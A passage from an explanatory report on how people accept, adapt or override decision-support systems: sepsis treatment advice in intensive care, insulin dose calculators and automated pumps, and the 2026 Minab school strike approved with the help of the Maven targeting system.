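The same study showed that "followed" and "overrode" poorly describe what many clinicians do with advice. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud on a video call while deciding how to treat four patients taken from real records. The clinicians received no advice for the first patient and increasingly detailed displays of advice for the other three. The researchers chose moments when the system disagreed with what doctors had most often done.

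Seven clinicians never let the advice affect a decision, and two accepted at least part of it every time. Three either followed it completely or set it aside. The largest group, twelve clinicians, did what the paper calls *negotiating*, which means accepting some parts of a recommendation and changing or delaying others. They did this in three ways:

- *Treatment.* One clinician accepted the advice to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added some.
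- *Quantity.* Another had already decided to give fluid and was happy to let the system settle how much.
- *Timing.* A third agreed that a vasopressor might be needed, but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours.

Negotiation lets a doctor use information the system lacks while keeping the rest of its recommendation, but it can also produce a treatment that nobody has evaluated. The system scores fluid and vasopressor doses as pairs, so a high score for "no extra fluid, more vasopressor" is little evidence that the same vasopressor dose would work well with a litre of fluid.

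Partial acceptance also makes a system's influence harder to measure. Clinicians agreed with the majority of senior doctors, who had decided without the system, in 63% of decisions made without advice and 50% of those made with it. But when clinicians who had advice departed from the senior doctors' choice, they fully matched the system's recommendation in only six of 36 decisions. The advice may have moved clinicians away from their usual treatment without leading them to fully adopt the system's, although the drop from 63% to 50% could be due to chance.

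### Eight kinds of information

Sivaraman's group next studied what a system could show besides a recommendation. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) began by joining six critical-care teams on morning rounds in four American hospitals. Clinicians saw little need for help with decisions that guidelines already settle, such as starting treatment quickly when they suspect sepsis. They were more interested in help with decisions doctors disagree about, such as how much fluid to give and when to withdraw treatment from a recovering patient. Many handle uncertainty by giving a little fluid and watching the patient's response, which one clinician called "diagnostic information."

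The researchers then built seven displays from eight kinds of information, which they call *reasoning cues*. The information came from the 100 past patients most similar to the current one. Twenty-five doctors in specialist training thought aloud as they worked through four complicated cases, three with different displays and one without AI.

| Information shown | What doctors did with it |
| --- | --- |
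| Features typical of similar patients | No visible influence |
| Features unusual among similar patients | Looked again at contradictory signs |
| Risk score | Felt surer of a plan if the score was high or low, and gathered more information if it was middling |
| Difference in risk between plans | Chose the safer plan, or felt free to choose if there was no difference |
| How often past doctors chose a plan | Felt reassured if it was common and reconsidered if it was rare |
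| Whether past doctors agreed on one plan | Leaned towards the agreed plan, or accepted that there was no single right answer |
| Mention of a plan | Considered an option they might have missed |
| Recommended plan | Confirmed, adopted, adapted or rejected it |

Merely mentioning a treatment could change what doctors considered. One patient was probably carrying too much fluid, and every display for his case mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove it. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of those 12 prescribed them. Of the six who saw no display, one considered them.

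A cue could also lead doctors away from the treatment it seemed to favour. A display flagged one woman's history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluid. Four of the five doctors who saw the display checked her other heart results, decided the problem had resolved, and concluded she could take more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. Nobody scored these decisions, so the study shows how information changed doctors' reasoning but not whether patients would have benefited.

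The displays withheld a recommendation when fewer than ten of the 100 similar patients had received a treatment. This was a simple way to suppress doubtful predictions, but it frustrated some doctors when it affected treatments they thought promising.

### When poor advice seemed to help

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that did score the decisions. In it, 228 American critical-care physicians each treated four to six difficult cases, one of them without AI. Five experts who hadn't seen the AI's advice had rated every possible treatment. The model's recommendations had looked better overall than the original doctors' decisions on nearly 7,000 past patients, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complicated case.

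Unlike the earlier think-aloud study, this one gave doctors information that the model did not use, including examination findings and scans. One woman with a kidney infection still had very low blood pressure after a litre of fluid. Her blood tests weren't back yet, but the doctors could read that her lungs crackled faintly, a possible sign that fluid was already collecting in them.

| Advice shown | Doctors chose a top-rated treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
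| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation and doctors who saw no advice both did far better than the recommendation itself. No format was significantly better than working unaided. The single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077), though its estimated benefit was smaller in the preregistered analysis. The single recommendation was clearly better than the list of options to avoid. When that list warned against good treatments, the share of doctors choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

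Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation helped by prompting doctors to think again and adapt it. They arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressor on the other. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of doctors who saw it chose a treatment next to it on the grid, compared with 25.5% of unaided doctors. These neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be top-rated than those further away. When the recommendation was good, doctors who saw it chose neighbouring treatments less often than unaided doctors did.

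The paper interprets this as doctors responding selectively to the quality of the advice, but the same pattern could appear if many doctors moved one step towards whatever the screen recommended. Without advice, nearly half of doctors chose an option one step away from the good recommendations, so moving one step would take them to the recommendation. They usually started further from the poor recommendations, so one step would take them only to an option next to the recommendation. Doctors also adopted the exact recommendation about as readily when it was poor as when it was good, which is hard to explain if they could tell the difference.

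The distinction matters because moving towards poor advice helps only if the best treatment lies in that direction, as seems to have been true in several of these six cases. If the doctor and the system are wrong in the same direction, as the forecaster and the algorithm were about the umbrella, moving towards the advice would leave the patient worse off or no better.

Some evidence suggests that the doctors did adapt. For the woman with the kidney infection, a single recommendation led to a 24-percentage-point increase in the share of doctors who chose to give fluid and add a vasopressor only if she didn't respond. The model could not have recommended that plan because it had no conditional options. A few doctors also wrote that the advice had made them reassess the patient, and one said it felt as if somebody were watching.

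### What counts as unsafe

All of these results depend on someone's judgment of which treatments are good. Without advice, doctors in the last experiment chose nearly eight different treatments per case, on average. The five experts disagreed enough to need a discussion about 28 of the 88 treatments they rated, and in some cases they rated several treatments as equally good. Their ratings are a reasonable standard, but nobody knows whether the patients would have survived on the treatments the experts preferred.

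Festor and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by making the unsafe doses extreme. In a pilot test, other doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. But extreme doses are easier to notice, so the 83% stopping rate probably overstates how well doctors would catch subtler errors, like those in the trauma experiment.

A dose far from normal practice could be dangerous or could be an improvement. The main reason to train such a system on survival is to find treatments that doctors overlook. In 2023, several clinicians rejected advice to start a vasopressor before giving fluid because it contradicted their training, although some research suggests that early vasopressors can help. Doctors who reliably stop unusual doses will protect patients from the system's worst errors but also prevent it from improving on current practice. Judging treatment plans by how closely they resemble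 human ones has the same weakness. The protocol *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* describes a survey that asks whether clinicians can tell AI treatment plans from human ones, which a system could pass by copying ordinary practice, including its mistakes.

### Whether the vigilance would last

The London doctors had good reasons to be alert. They knew that nobody had tested the system on live patients and that researchers were recording their answers, and they had no other patients to look after. They could take as long as they liked, and those with eye-tracking data spent about five and a half minutes on each case.

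Unsafe advice was also common in the simulation, at one recommendation in three. If it were one in 100 on a real ward, and doctors stopped safe and unsafe advice at the same rates as in the simulation, they would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. A hospital would probably not keep a system whose users rejected three in ten of its recommendations when nearly all of the rejected ones were safe. If doctors learned to reject fewer, they might also catch fewer of the unsafe ones. The radiologists who came to override their embolism tool less often may have changed in this way.

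Hospitals had not adopted any of the main AI systems for recommending sepsis treatment when *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* appeared in April 2026, so their effects in routine care had not been observed. In routine care, unlike in the simulation, doctors see how the patient responds, and a nurse adjusting a vasopressor to reach a target can turn it down when the blood pressure climbs too high, even if nobody noticed that the original advice was wrong. A system that gave its doses automatically, as the London doctors had to imagine, would remove much of that protection unless the nurse could still change the doses.

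## Insulin doses and what only the user knows

People with type 1 diabetes choose their insulin doses several times a day, with no nurse to lower a dose if they misjudge it. Their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they inject it or wear a pump that delivers it. Many work out their mealtime doses with a *dose calculator* in the pump or a phone app. The user is both operator and patient, and the information the calculator lacks is often how she feels or what she is about to do.

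### Seven units for lunch

The usual formula has three parts:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ grams that one unit covers + (current glucose − target) ÷ fall in glucose per unit − insulin still active

Suppose a woman is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, and one unit of insulin covers 10 g. She needs 6 units for the food. Her glucose is 170 mg/dL, which is 60 above her target of 110, and one unit lowers it by 30, so she needs 2 more. One unit from an earlier dose is still active. The calculator suggests 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units.

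Calculators are good at this arithmetic. Knight, McIntyre and colleagues (2016), in *Qualitative assessment of user experiences of a novel smart phone application*, cite a comparison in which people got 63% of doses wrong by hand and 6% wrong with a calculator. But in a simulation, Buchanan and colleagues found that identical settings produced different doses on different brands of pump, mainly because the brands handle active insulin differently. According to DiabetesNet's *bolus calculator* page, most calculators don't subtract surplus active insulin from the part of the dose that covers food. Both methods give 7 units here, but if her glucose had been on target, subtracting the surplus would give 5 units and not subtracting it would give 6.

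The formula has no place for several things she may know:

| What she knows | Change to the dose | New dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She will cycle for 50 minutes at a moderate pace | Cut by a third | 4.7 units |
| She has had several alcoholic drinks | Leave out the correction for high glucose | 5 or 6 units, depending on the pump |
| She has an infection | Often more insulin, by an amount that varies | Perhaps above 7 units |
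| The plate may hold 40 g, not 60 g | Recalculate the food part | 5 units |

The exercise figure comes from guidance that Groat built into an experimental calculator for a doctoral thesis, *iDECIDE* (2017). The cuts ranged from 10% for a short, light session to 67% for more than an hour of vigorous exercise. Clinics may now use other figures, and users need to adapt them to their own responses. The alcohol rule is a setting in RapidCalc, the app that Knight and colleagues tested. Alcohol can lower glucose hours after the last drink, and an extra correction dose at that point would lower it further.

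Feeling ill could mean she needs more insulin or less. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* lists illness, the days before a period and fatty meals among the things that can raise insulin needs. But if she might vomit her lunch, taking 6 units to cover it could be dangerous.

Doubts about the carbohydrate count are usually justified. Patients in *Comprehensive Analysis of the Real Lifestyles of T1D Patients* made significant errors for 56% of cooked meals and were right about only 19%. If the plate holds 40 g and she takes 7 units, the 2 extra units will lower her glucose to 50 mg/dL, which is 60 below target and low enough to impair her thinking. If she takes too little, her glucose will stay high until she takes more. So when she is unsure, she can take part of the dose now and decide on the rest later. One commenter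 on a forum run by T1D Exchange, a diabetes organisation, does this for slowly digested food and sets a phone reminder for the second half.

### How often users change the dose

Pump and app records make these overrides easier to count than overrides by doctors or pilots. Groat, Grando and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Management Behaviors in Adults on Insulin Pump Therapy*, analysed about a month of records from each of 19 adults. *Glucose Control, Disease Burden, and Educational Gaps* compared 842 doses with an app's suggestions, and *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator* followed 25 people. DeSalvo, Linde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes*, studied 74 children and teenagers in their first months with an automated pump.

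| Study | Took the suggested dose | Took more | Took less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groat and colleagues | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| *Glucose Control, Disease Burden, and Educational Gaps* | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator* | 89% to 91% | – | – |
| DeSalvo and colleagues | 96% to 98% | – | – |

The 19 adults varied widely. One changed about half of the suggested doses, while eight changed fewer than a tenth. The diabetes specialist Irl Hirsch, cited by DiabetesNet, suggests that users may need to override the pump up to 25% of the time because of circumstances it has no data on. If he is right, most of these users override too rarely, but the 25% figure is one clinician's judgment.

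The records also leave out some overrides. Users in Groat and colleagues' study took 13% of their doses without consulting the calculator. A T1D Exchange commenter who rarely edits the suggested dose admitted to raising or lowering the carbohydrate figure instead, which a pump would record as accepting its advice.

Unlike Groat and colleagues, Knight and colleagues asked for reasons, in a group interview with seven app users. Four had overridden the app's dose for reasons such as activity or snacks. One woman said she trusted the app but sometimes had to change its dose, and the group agreed. One man's settings doubled his dose per gram of carbohydrate at dinner. The app counted a snack between four and five o'clock as dinner, so he ignored its suggestion. Overrides can also come from frustration. A T1D Exchange commenter described "rage bolusing", or taking more insulin in frustration when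 an earlier dose seems not to be working.

The effect on glucose of changing the suggested dose is hard to judge. In *Glucose Control, Disease Burden, and Educational Gaps*, glucose followed a similar course whether users took the suggested dose, more, or less. This could be because users were correctly allowing for facts the app lacked, or because most changes were too small to show up among everything else that affects glucose. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of users' reasons, made at the time, and an estimate of what the suggested dose would have done.

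A more sophisticated calculator can lead users to override more of its doses. In *Safety and efficacy of an adaptive bolus calculator for Type 1 diabetes*, adults spent 12 weeks with a calculator that personalised its doses and 12 with an ordinary one. They accepted 78.7% of the personalised meal doses and 93.5% of the ordinary ones, according to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. They also made larger cuts to the personalised doses, and their glucose control was no better with the personalised calculator. The review suggests that users may not have trusted it, but they may have been right to think some doses were too high.

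Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues had more success with a system that revised users' dose settings once a week (*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses*, 2025). Users overrode only 41 of 504 recommendations. Their HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over months, fell by 0.4 percentage points more than in a group with an ordinary calculator. Users may have accepted so many recommendations because weekly settings depend mainly on past glucose readings, which the system has, while the dose for one lunch may depend on the afternoon's plans. The two systems used different algorithms, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

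A user may know about a bike ride but not how much insulin to leave out for it. All 19 pump users whom Groat interviewed had learned about exercise by trial and error, and only two mentioned teaching from a health professional. Some thought exercise always lowered their glucose, while others said it depended on the type or time of day. Sixteen said they adjusted their insulin for exercise, but the records showed only seven doing so. The real gap is probably smaller, because nine people had no data on what they actually did. Participants checked their glucose near the time of 61% of exercise sessions but only 27% of drinking occasions, although alcohol can also cause dangerously low glucose.

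### Telling an automated pump

Automated insulin delivery connects an insulin pump to a glucose sensor under the skin. *What training and support do people need* (Lawton, Kyle and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Control-IQ, which predicts glucose half an hour ahead and adjusts the flow of insulin every five minutes. If the user goes for a bike ride without telling the system, it can respond once glucose starts to fall. But insulin keeps working for hours, so reducing the flow at that point doesn't affect the insulin already in the body.

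Users can therefore announce exercise in advance. Control-IQ's exercise mode raises the bottom of its target range from about 113 to 142 mg/dL. In *Performance of Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm with Moderate Intensity Exercise*, 12 adults either raised the target or reduced background insulin 90 minutes before exercise. Nobody had low blood sugar overnight, but eight people had it at least once during the 54-hour study. Everyone announced the exercise, so the study doesn't show how much the announcements helped.

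A 90-minute lead means that the user has to tell the system about exercise 90 minutes before it begins. A child who joins a game in the playground can't give that much notice. The young people in DeSalvo and colleagues' study had their pump's activity feature on for a median of 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes a day. None had severe low blood sugar in three months, so many may have managed without the feature.

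Other controls let the user adjust insulin without naing a reason. The CamAPS FX system has a "Boost" button for more insulin and an "Ease-off" button for less, which users could press during a fever or a nervous morning. Royston, Bergford and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″*, analysed a year of data from 7,464 users. These users spent a median of 0% of their time with glucose below 70 mg/dL during Boost, compared with 2.1% otherwise. Users started Boost at 229 mg/dL on average, far above a low, so this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

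Some users get the same effect by giving the system false information. When changing her settings didn't work, a woman in *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* entered "fake carbs" to make her system deliver insulin more aggressively. This tells the system that she needs more insulin in the only form it accepts, but later doses may then depend on food she never ate.

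Meals matter more than exercise for most users, because they happen every day and raise glucose faster than a pump can respond. Users get the best results when they announce meals precisely. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a trial in which teenagers who counted carbohydrate kept their glucose in range 80.3% of the time, compared with 73.5% for those who chose from three fixed meal sizes. *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas* reports that without an announcement, glucose tends to rise sharply after the meal and then fall too low. Announcing matters less for small meals. In *The CRUMB study*, 20 young people ate breakfasts with 30 g of carbohydrate, and the change in glucose after four hours did not differ significantly between announced and unannounced meals.

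Announcing a meal late can be worse than not announcing it. Suppose the woman's glucose is on target, with no earlier insulin active, when she eats her 60 g lunch and forgets to announce it. An hour later, her glucose is 120 mg/dL above target, and the pump has automatically added 2 units. If she now enters the full meal, the formula gives 6 units for the food and 4 for the high glucose, although the food caused the high glucose. With the pump's 2 units, she could get 12 units for a meal that needed 6. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that some calculators leave out the insulin the pump has added automatically. It advises users to reduce or skip a late dose and accept higher glucose for a while.

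Automated pumps can compensate for smaller dosing errors. In *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm with Meal Bolus*, 10 of 12 adults avoided low blood sugar after a mealtime dose that was 30% too large.

That tolerance may encourage people to announce less. *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* found that the carbohydrate young users entered fell from 236 g to 184 g a day over four years, at an age when most people eat more. Their time in range fell from 81% to 65%. Missed announcements probably don't fully explain this, since many newly diagnosed children still make some of their own insulin at first.

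### When low glucose impairs judgment

A user whose glucose is falling may have to reject a dose, eat something or stop driving just as she becomes less able to decide. Below about 54 mg/dL, people with type 1 diabetes suffer serious lapses in thinking and may later lose consciousness, according to *Diabetes mellitus and road traffic* (2023), a position paper from the Austrian Diabetes Association. Milder effects start at higher glucose levels. In simulator studies described in *Hypoglycemia and safe driving*, drivers crossed the midline, sped or braked inappropriately at about 61 to 72 mg/dL.

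She may also not know that she is low, even when the sensor shows it. According to *Cognitive deficits associated with impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes*, between 17% and 25% of people with type 1 diabetes have trouble sensing lows, which makes them six times as likely to have a severe low, one that requires somebody else's help.

Suppose a low-glucose alarm is right four times in five (odds of 4 to 1), and it sounds while the user feels fine. If she usually notices her lows, she might feel fine in 20% of real lows and 90% of false alarms, so the odds that she is low fall to slightly below even. But if she has lost her warning symptoms, she would feel fine about 90% of the time in either case, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. Neither result justifies ignoring the alarm, because a finger-prick test takes moments and unnecessary sugar does far less harm than an untreated low.

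Automatic suspension doesn't depend on her response. Control-IQ reduces background insulin when it predicts that glucose will fall below its target range, and stops it at 70 mg/dL. One user told Lawton and colleagues that night-time lows had stopped since switching to the system. But suspension can't remove a mealtime dose. If her background insulin is 0.8 units an hour, stopping it for an hour prevents at most a 24 mg/dL fall, but the misjudged meal had put her 60 mg/dL below target, so she still has to eat, or somebody has to help her.

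People with low glucose can also treat it badly. One app user whom Knight and colleagues interviewed nearly always overate when low, and liked having an exact amount of carbohydrate to follow. A man in the same group had learned to eat a fixed amount when his glucose was about 60 mg/dL. When he entered that food, the app counted it as a snack and suggested a unit of insulin to cover it. He had a rule from his training to check the advice against, and he refused the insulin even though his glucose was low enough to impair judgment.

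Routine checks, done whether or not the user feels well, can catch low blood sugar before it affects the decision. In the United Kingdom, drivers who use insulin are advised to test before setting off and at least every two hours on the road, according to *Driving-Related Glucose Monitoring Practices Among Insulin-Treated Adults With Type 2 Diabetes*.

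## The Minab school strike and fast target approval

A person choosing an insulin dose often knows the information her calculator is missing. By contrast, the American commanders who approved a missile strike on a building in the Iranian town of Minab in February 2026 apparently did not know that it was a school. Their targeting database listed it as a military site. An intelligence analyst had noted changes there seven years earlier, but in a system that was not linked to that database.

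The strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the morning of 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times published in September. It reports that two Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from Just Security, reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

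Bloomberg puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. According to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites the Iranian authorities' figure of at least 175. Some reports, including Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), say at least 168 children and adults died in total.

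The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military investigation had found American forces likely responsible, as Stewart and Ali (2026) note in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon has not published its full investigation, so most of what is known about the decision comes from anonymous officials.

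### How a school stayed on the list as a naval base

The building was once inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Its conversion into a school left many visible signs.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2013 | Satellite images show the building and the base in one compound |
| By 2016 | A fence separates the building from the base, and it has its own entrance |
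| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2018 | Images show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | An analyst records changes at the site in a digital tool |
| After 2019 | Analysts review the building several more times, but nobody corrects the targeting database |
| February 2026 | The site enters the planning system as a Revolutionary Guard facility |

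The analyst's tool was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to an earlier Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff often have to update it by hand. At least two systems in which analysts comment on satellite images have historically had no link to it. MIDB's replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

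MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. Checking the school against such a list would therefore have meant consulting the same database that had misclassified it.

Targeting officials were reportedly using seven-year-old images, but the images' age can't fully explain the mistake, because images from 2019 should already have shown the walls, the separate entrance and the playground. Someone also had to look for signs that the site's use had changed, and a reviewer who starts from a record labeled "naval facility" has little reason to look.

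According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of a CNN report, analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first. That order makes sense if the main worry is missing the target, because a missile launcher can move away from its recorded location. But a building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same, and a missile guided by an old record will then hit the intended building but harm people who were not the intended target.

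### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is the US military's main program for planning strikes. It combines more than 150 data sources, including satellite images, drone video and radar. According to Air Force Times, it classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. It can also suggest targets and help staff rank them, as Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

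Planners entered the Minab site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven with other potential targets. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, gave high priority to the Guard's navy, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Maven therefore helped put the site on the first day's list, but people had created the false label years before.

Accounts differ on how large a role AI played in choosing the targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested about 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Albergotti's sources say a fixed site such as Minab would probably have come from a list the military had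 compiled over decades. The three accounts could be consistent if the system picked the 1,000 sites from such a list.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. Diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before the attack, which left only days to assess and approve the targets, according to The New Indian Express.

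If "a matter of days" means three, a single team working around the clock would have just over four minutes per target. Ten teams would have about 43 minutes per target. That is enough time to read a file and confirm that its entries are consistent, but perhaps not to check whether they are still accurate.

High volume also makes rare errors likely. Suppose 300 of the targets have out-of-date records, and one in 100 of those records describes a building that civilians now use. A commander could be 99% sure of each of the 300 targets and still expect to hit three civilian buildings. Officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the site's military status stayed high throughout the approval process. That confidence might have been reasonable for a typical target, but it was a poor basis for approving hundreds without further checks.

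Unlike a pilot with a collision warning, the commanders faced a deadline that their own government had set. They had a military reason to move fast, because the plan was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Delaying a strike on an active naval headquarters could have allowed its staff and equipment to leave. But since the commanders could not reverse a strike, they could have postponed the bombing of any single doubtful site to a later day while somebody checked it.

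### Which checks were compulsory

Several people normally examine a target before a launch, including intelligence analysts, image specialists, lawyers and commanders. Some of their checks are required, while others are up to a commander.

| Check | Status | At Minab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinguishing military from civilian sites | Compulsory | The database listed the school as military |
| Heeding warnings that records are out of date | Commanders could proceed despite them | Commanders reportedly bypassed them |
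| "Target vetting", an extra review of the intelligence and any new images | Optional | Unclear whether it took place |
| Review by civilian-harm specialists | Optional, but routine in recent years | Did not take place |

The warnings matter most for judging the commanders. According to CNN, the databases flagged intelligence on potential targets as severely out of date, and senior commanders went ahead for "expediency". "It was obviously old info," one source said. The people approving the strike lacked the decisive fact, but the warnings gave them reason to look for it.

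A warning that intelligence is old is weak evidence that a target is wrong. Much of the intelligence for the opening strikes was more than ten years old, so the warning could not have justified cancelling every target that carried one. But it did justify a check, especially when a mistake could kill more than a hundred children. A search of public sources might have been enough to identify the school, which appeared even in Iranian business listings. If such a search took 20 minutes per target, 28 analysts could have covered 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift.

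Properly updating the records would have taken far longer. The military began revising several thousand outdated targets in North Korea in 2017, and the work required new satellite images and other intelligence and took more than a year. The commanders could not have done that for Iran in a few days. But they could have searched public sources first and kept the slower work for sites where the search raised doubts.

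One former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip target vetting before the first day of a campaign. Centcom did review its targets, but it isn't publicly known whether that review included vetting, which is optional.

The civilian-harm specialists could have provided a more independent check, because their work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target. The Biden administration had expanded these teams after a drone strike in Kabul mistakenly killed ten civilians in 2021. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut them by about 90%, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Planners had also decided not to involve the group, so the cuts weren't the only reason the review didn't happen. Officials don't know whether the specialists would have raised doubts about the school.

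Adding more reviewers helps less when they all rely on the same record. If four people each have an independent, even chance of spotting an error, all four will miss it one time in 16. If all four read the same database entry and check nothing else, the last three reviews add almost nothing. As with the radiologists' double counting, several people's agreement then creates confidence that only one source supports. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

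### Whether people or software caused the error

Former military officials who spoke to Albergotti in March blamed people. They said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add this information to the database. Their account explains how the wrong label arose and persisted, but not why nobody caught it in the final days.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later told Bloomberg that another reason was that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear where that expectation came from.

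A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract.

These accounts are compatible. Checking the intelligence may not have been Maven's job, as Palantir says, even if some staff behaved as though it were, as the investigators say. If Maven did not look for outdated records, the absence of a warning was equally likely whether a record was right or wrong, so it was no evidence that the record was right. Treating it as reassurance would be close to what Skitka called an omission error, except that the aid her students used was designed to announce the events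 it missed.

A plain statement of which checks Maven did not make might have helped more here than feature transparency. Staff could know that Maven used satellite images and still wrongly assume that it compared them with the label in the database. But no one would have learned from such a statement that the building was a school, and warnings about the age of the records had not stopped the strikes.

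It is uncertain how much overreliance contributed. Officials told Bloomberg that "some" staff relied too heavily on Maven, but it isn't public whether those staff handled the Minab file or would have checked it without Maven. The evidence for the false record is much stronger, because satellite images confirm the changes and several news organisations independently reported the database failure. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, blamed neglect of the people who do targeting work. He told Bloomberg that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

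### Whether more AI would have caught it

Albergotti clears AI of blame and also argues that an internet search or a closer automated look at the images could have prevented the strike. The military already had software that could compare satellite images in fine detail, but reviewers usually requested that comparison after noticing an anomaly. If they trusted the record and saw nothing odd, they would have had no reason to request it.

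Running the comparison on every target would remove that obstacle, and it probably would have produced a warning at Minab because the evidence there was plain. It is harder to know whether it would catch errors nobody has found. An unmarked clinic, or a barracks where displaced families had recently moved in, could look unchanged from above and have no entry online.

False alarms would be another drawback. Suppose that five of 1,000 targets are really civilian sites, and that an automated check catches four of them but also flags 5% of the other targets. Analysts would have 54 warnings to investigate, about 50 of them false. At an hour each, this would take 54 hours, much less than re-examining all 1,000 targets. The check would be worthwhile if commanders held the flagged targets until analysts had investigated them. If commanders could bypass these warnings as they reportedly bypassed the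 others, the check might achieve little.

A flag that identifies a playground is more useful than one that gives only a file's age, because reviewers can tell what to check and fewer targets are flagged. But it might also lead reviewers to check unflagged targets less carefully, including the fifth civilian site.

### Changes since the strike

Palantir has since built a check of this kind. According to a person familiar with the work, Maven can now re-examine the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target, and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the check had already caught some anomalies. There are no public figures on how many errors it misses or how many of its warnings are false.

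The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April. An updated section says commands should set guidance on reducing civilian injuries and consider criteria for positively identifying a target. The doctrine also calls for targeting staff to share standard data and not rely on local databases, but acknowledges that no single system yet connects them all. MIDB was still the authoritative source. In late June, the Pentagon introduced an AI project similar to proposals for checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps.

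These changes mostly address how information reaches the people who approve strikes, and do less to address the pace of the strikes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, by the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That is an average of more than 340 a day.

### What remains unpublished

The investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April, but the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing in October. Officials then planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report. Draft bills in Congress would require the Pentagon to hand it over.

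Secrecy may also have limited what the military learned. In CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), sources say Centcom restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used the information. By early July, the military had not begun a standard post-strike review of all the intelligence. One official said the separate investigation was meant to replace that review, while a source said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

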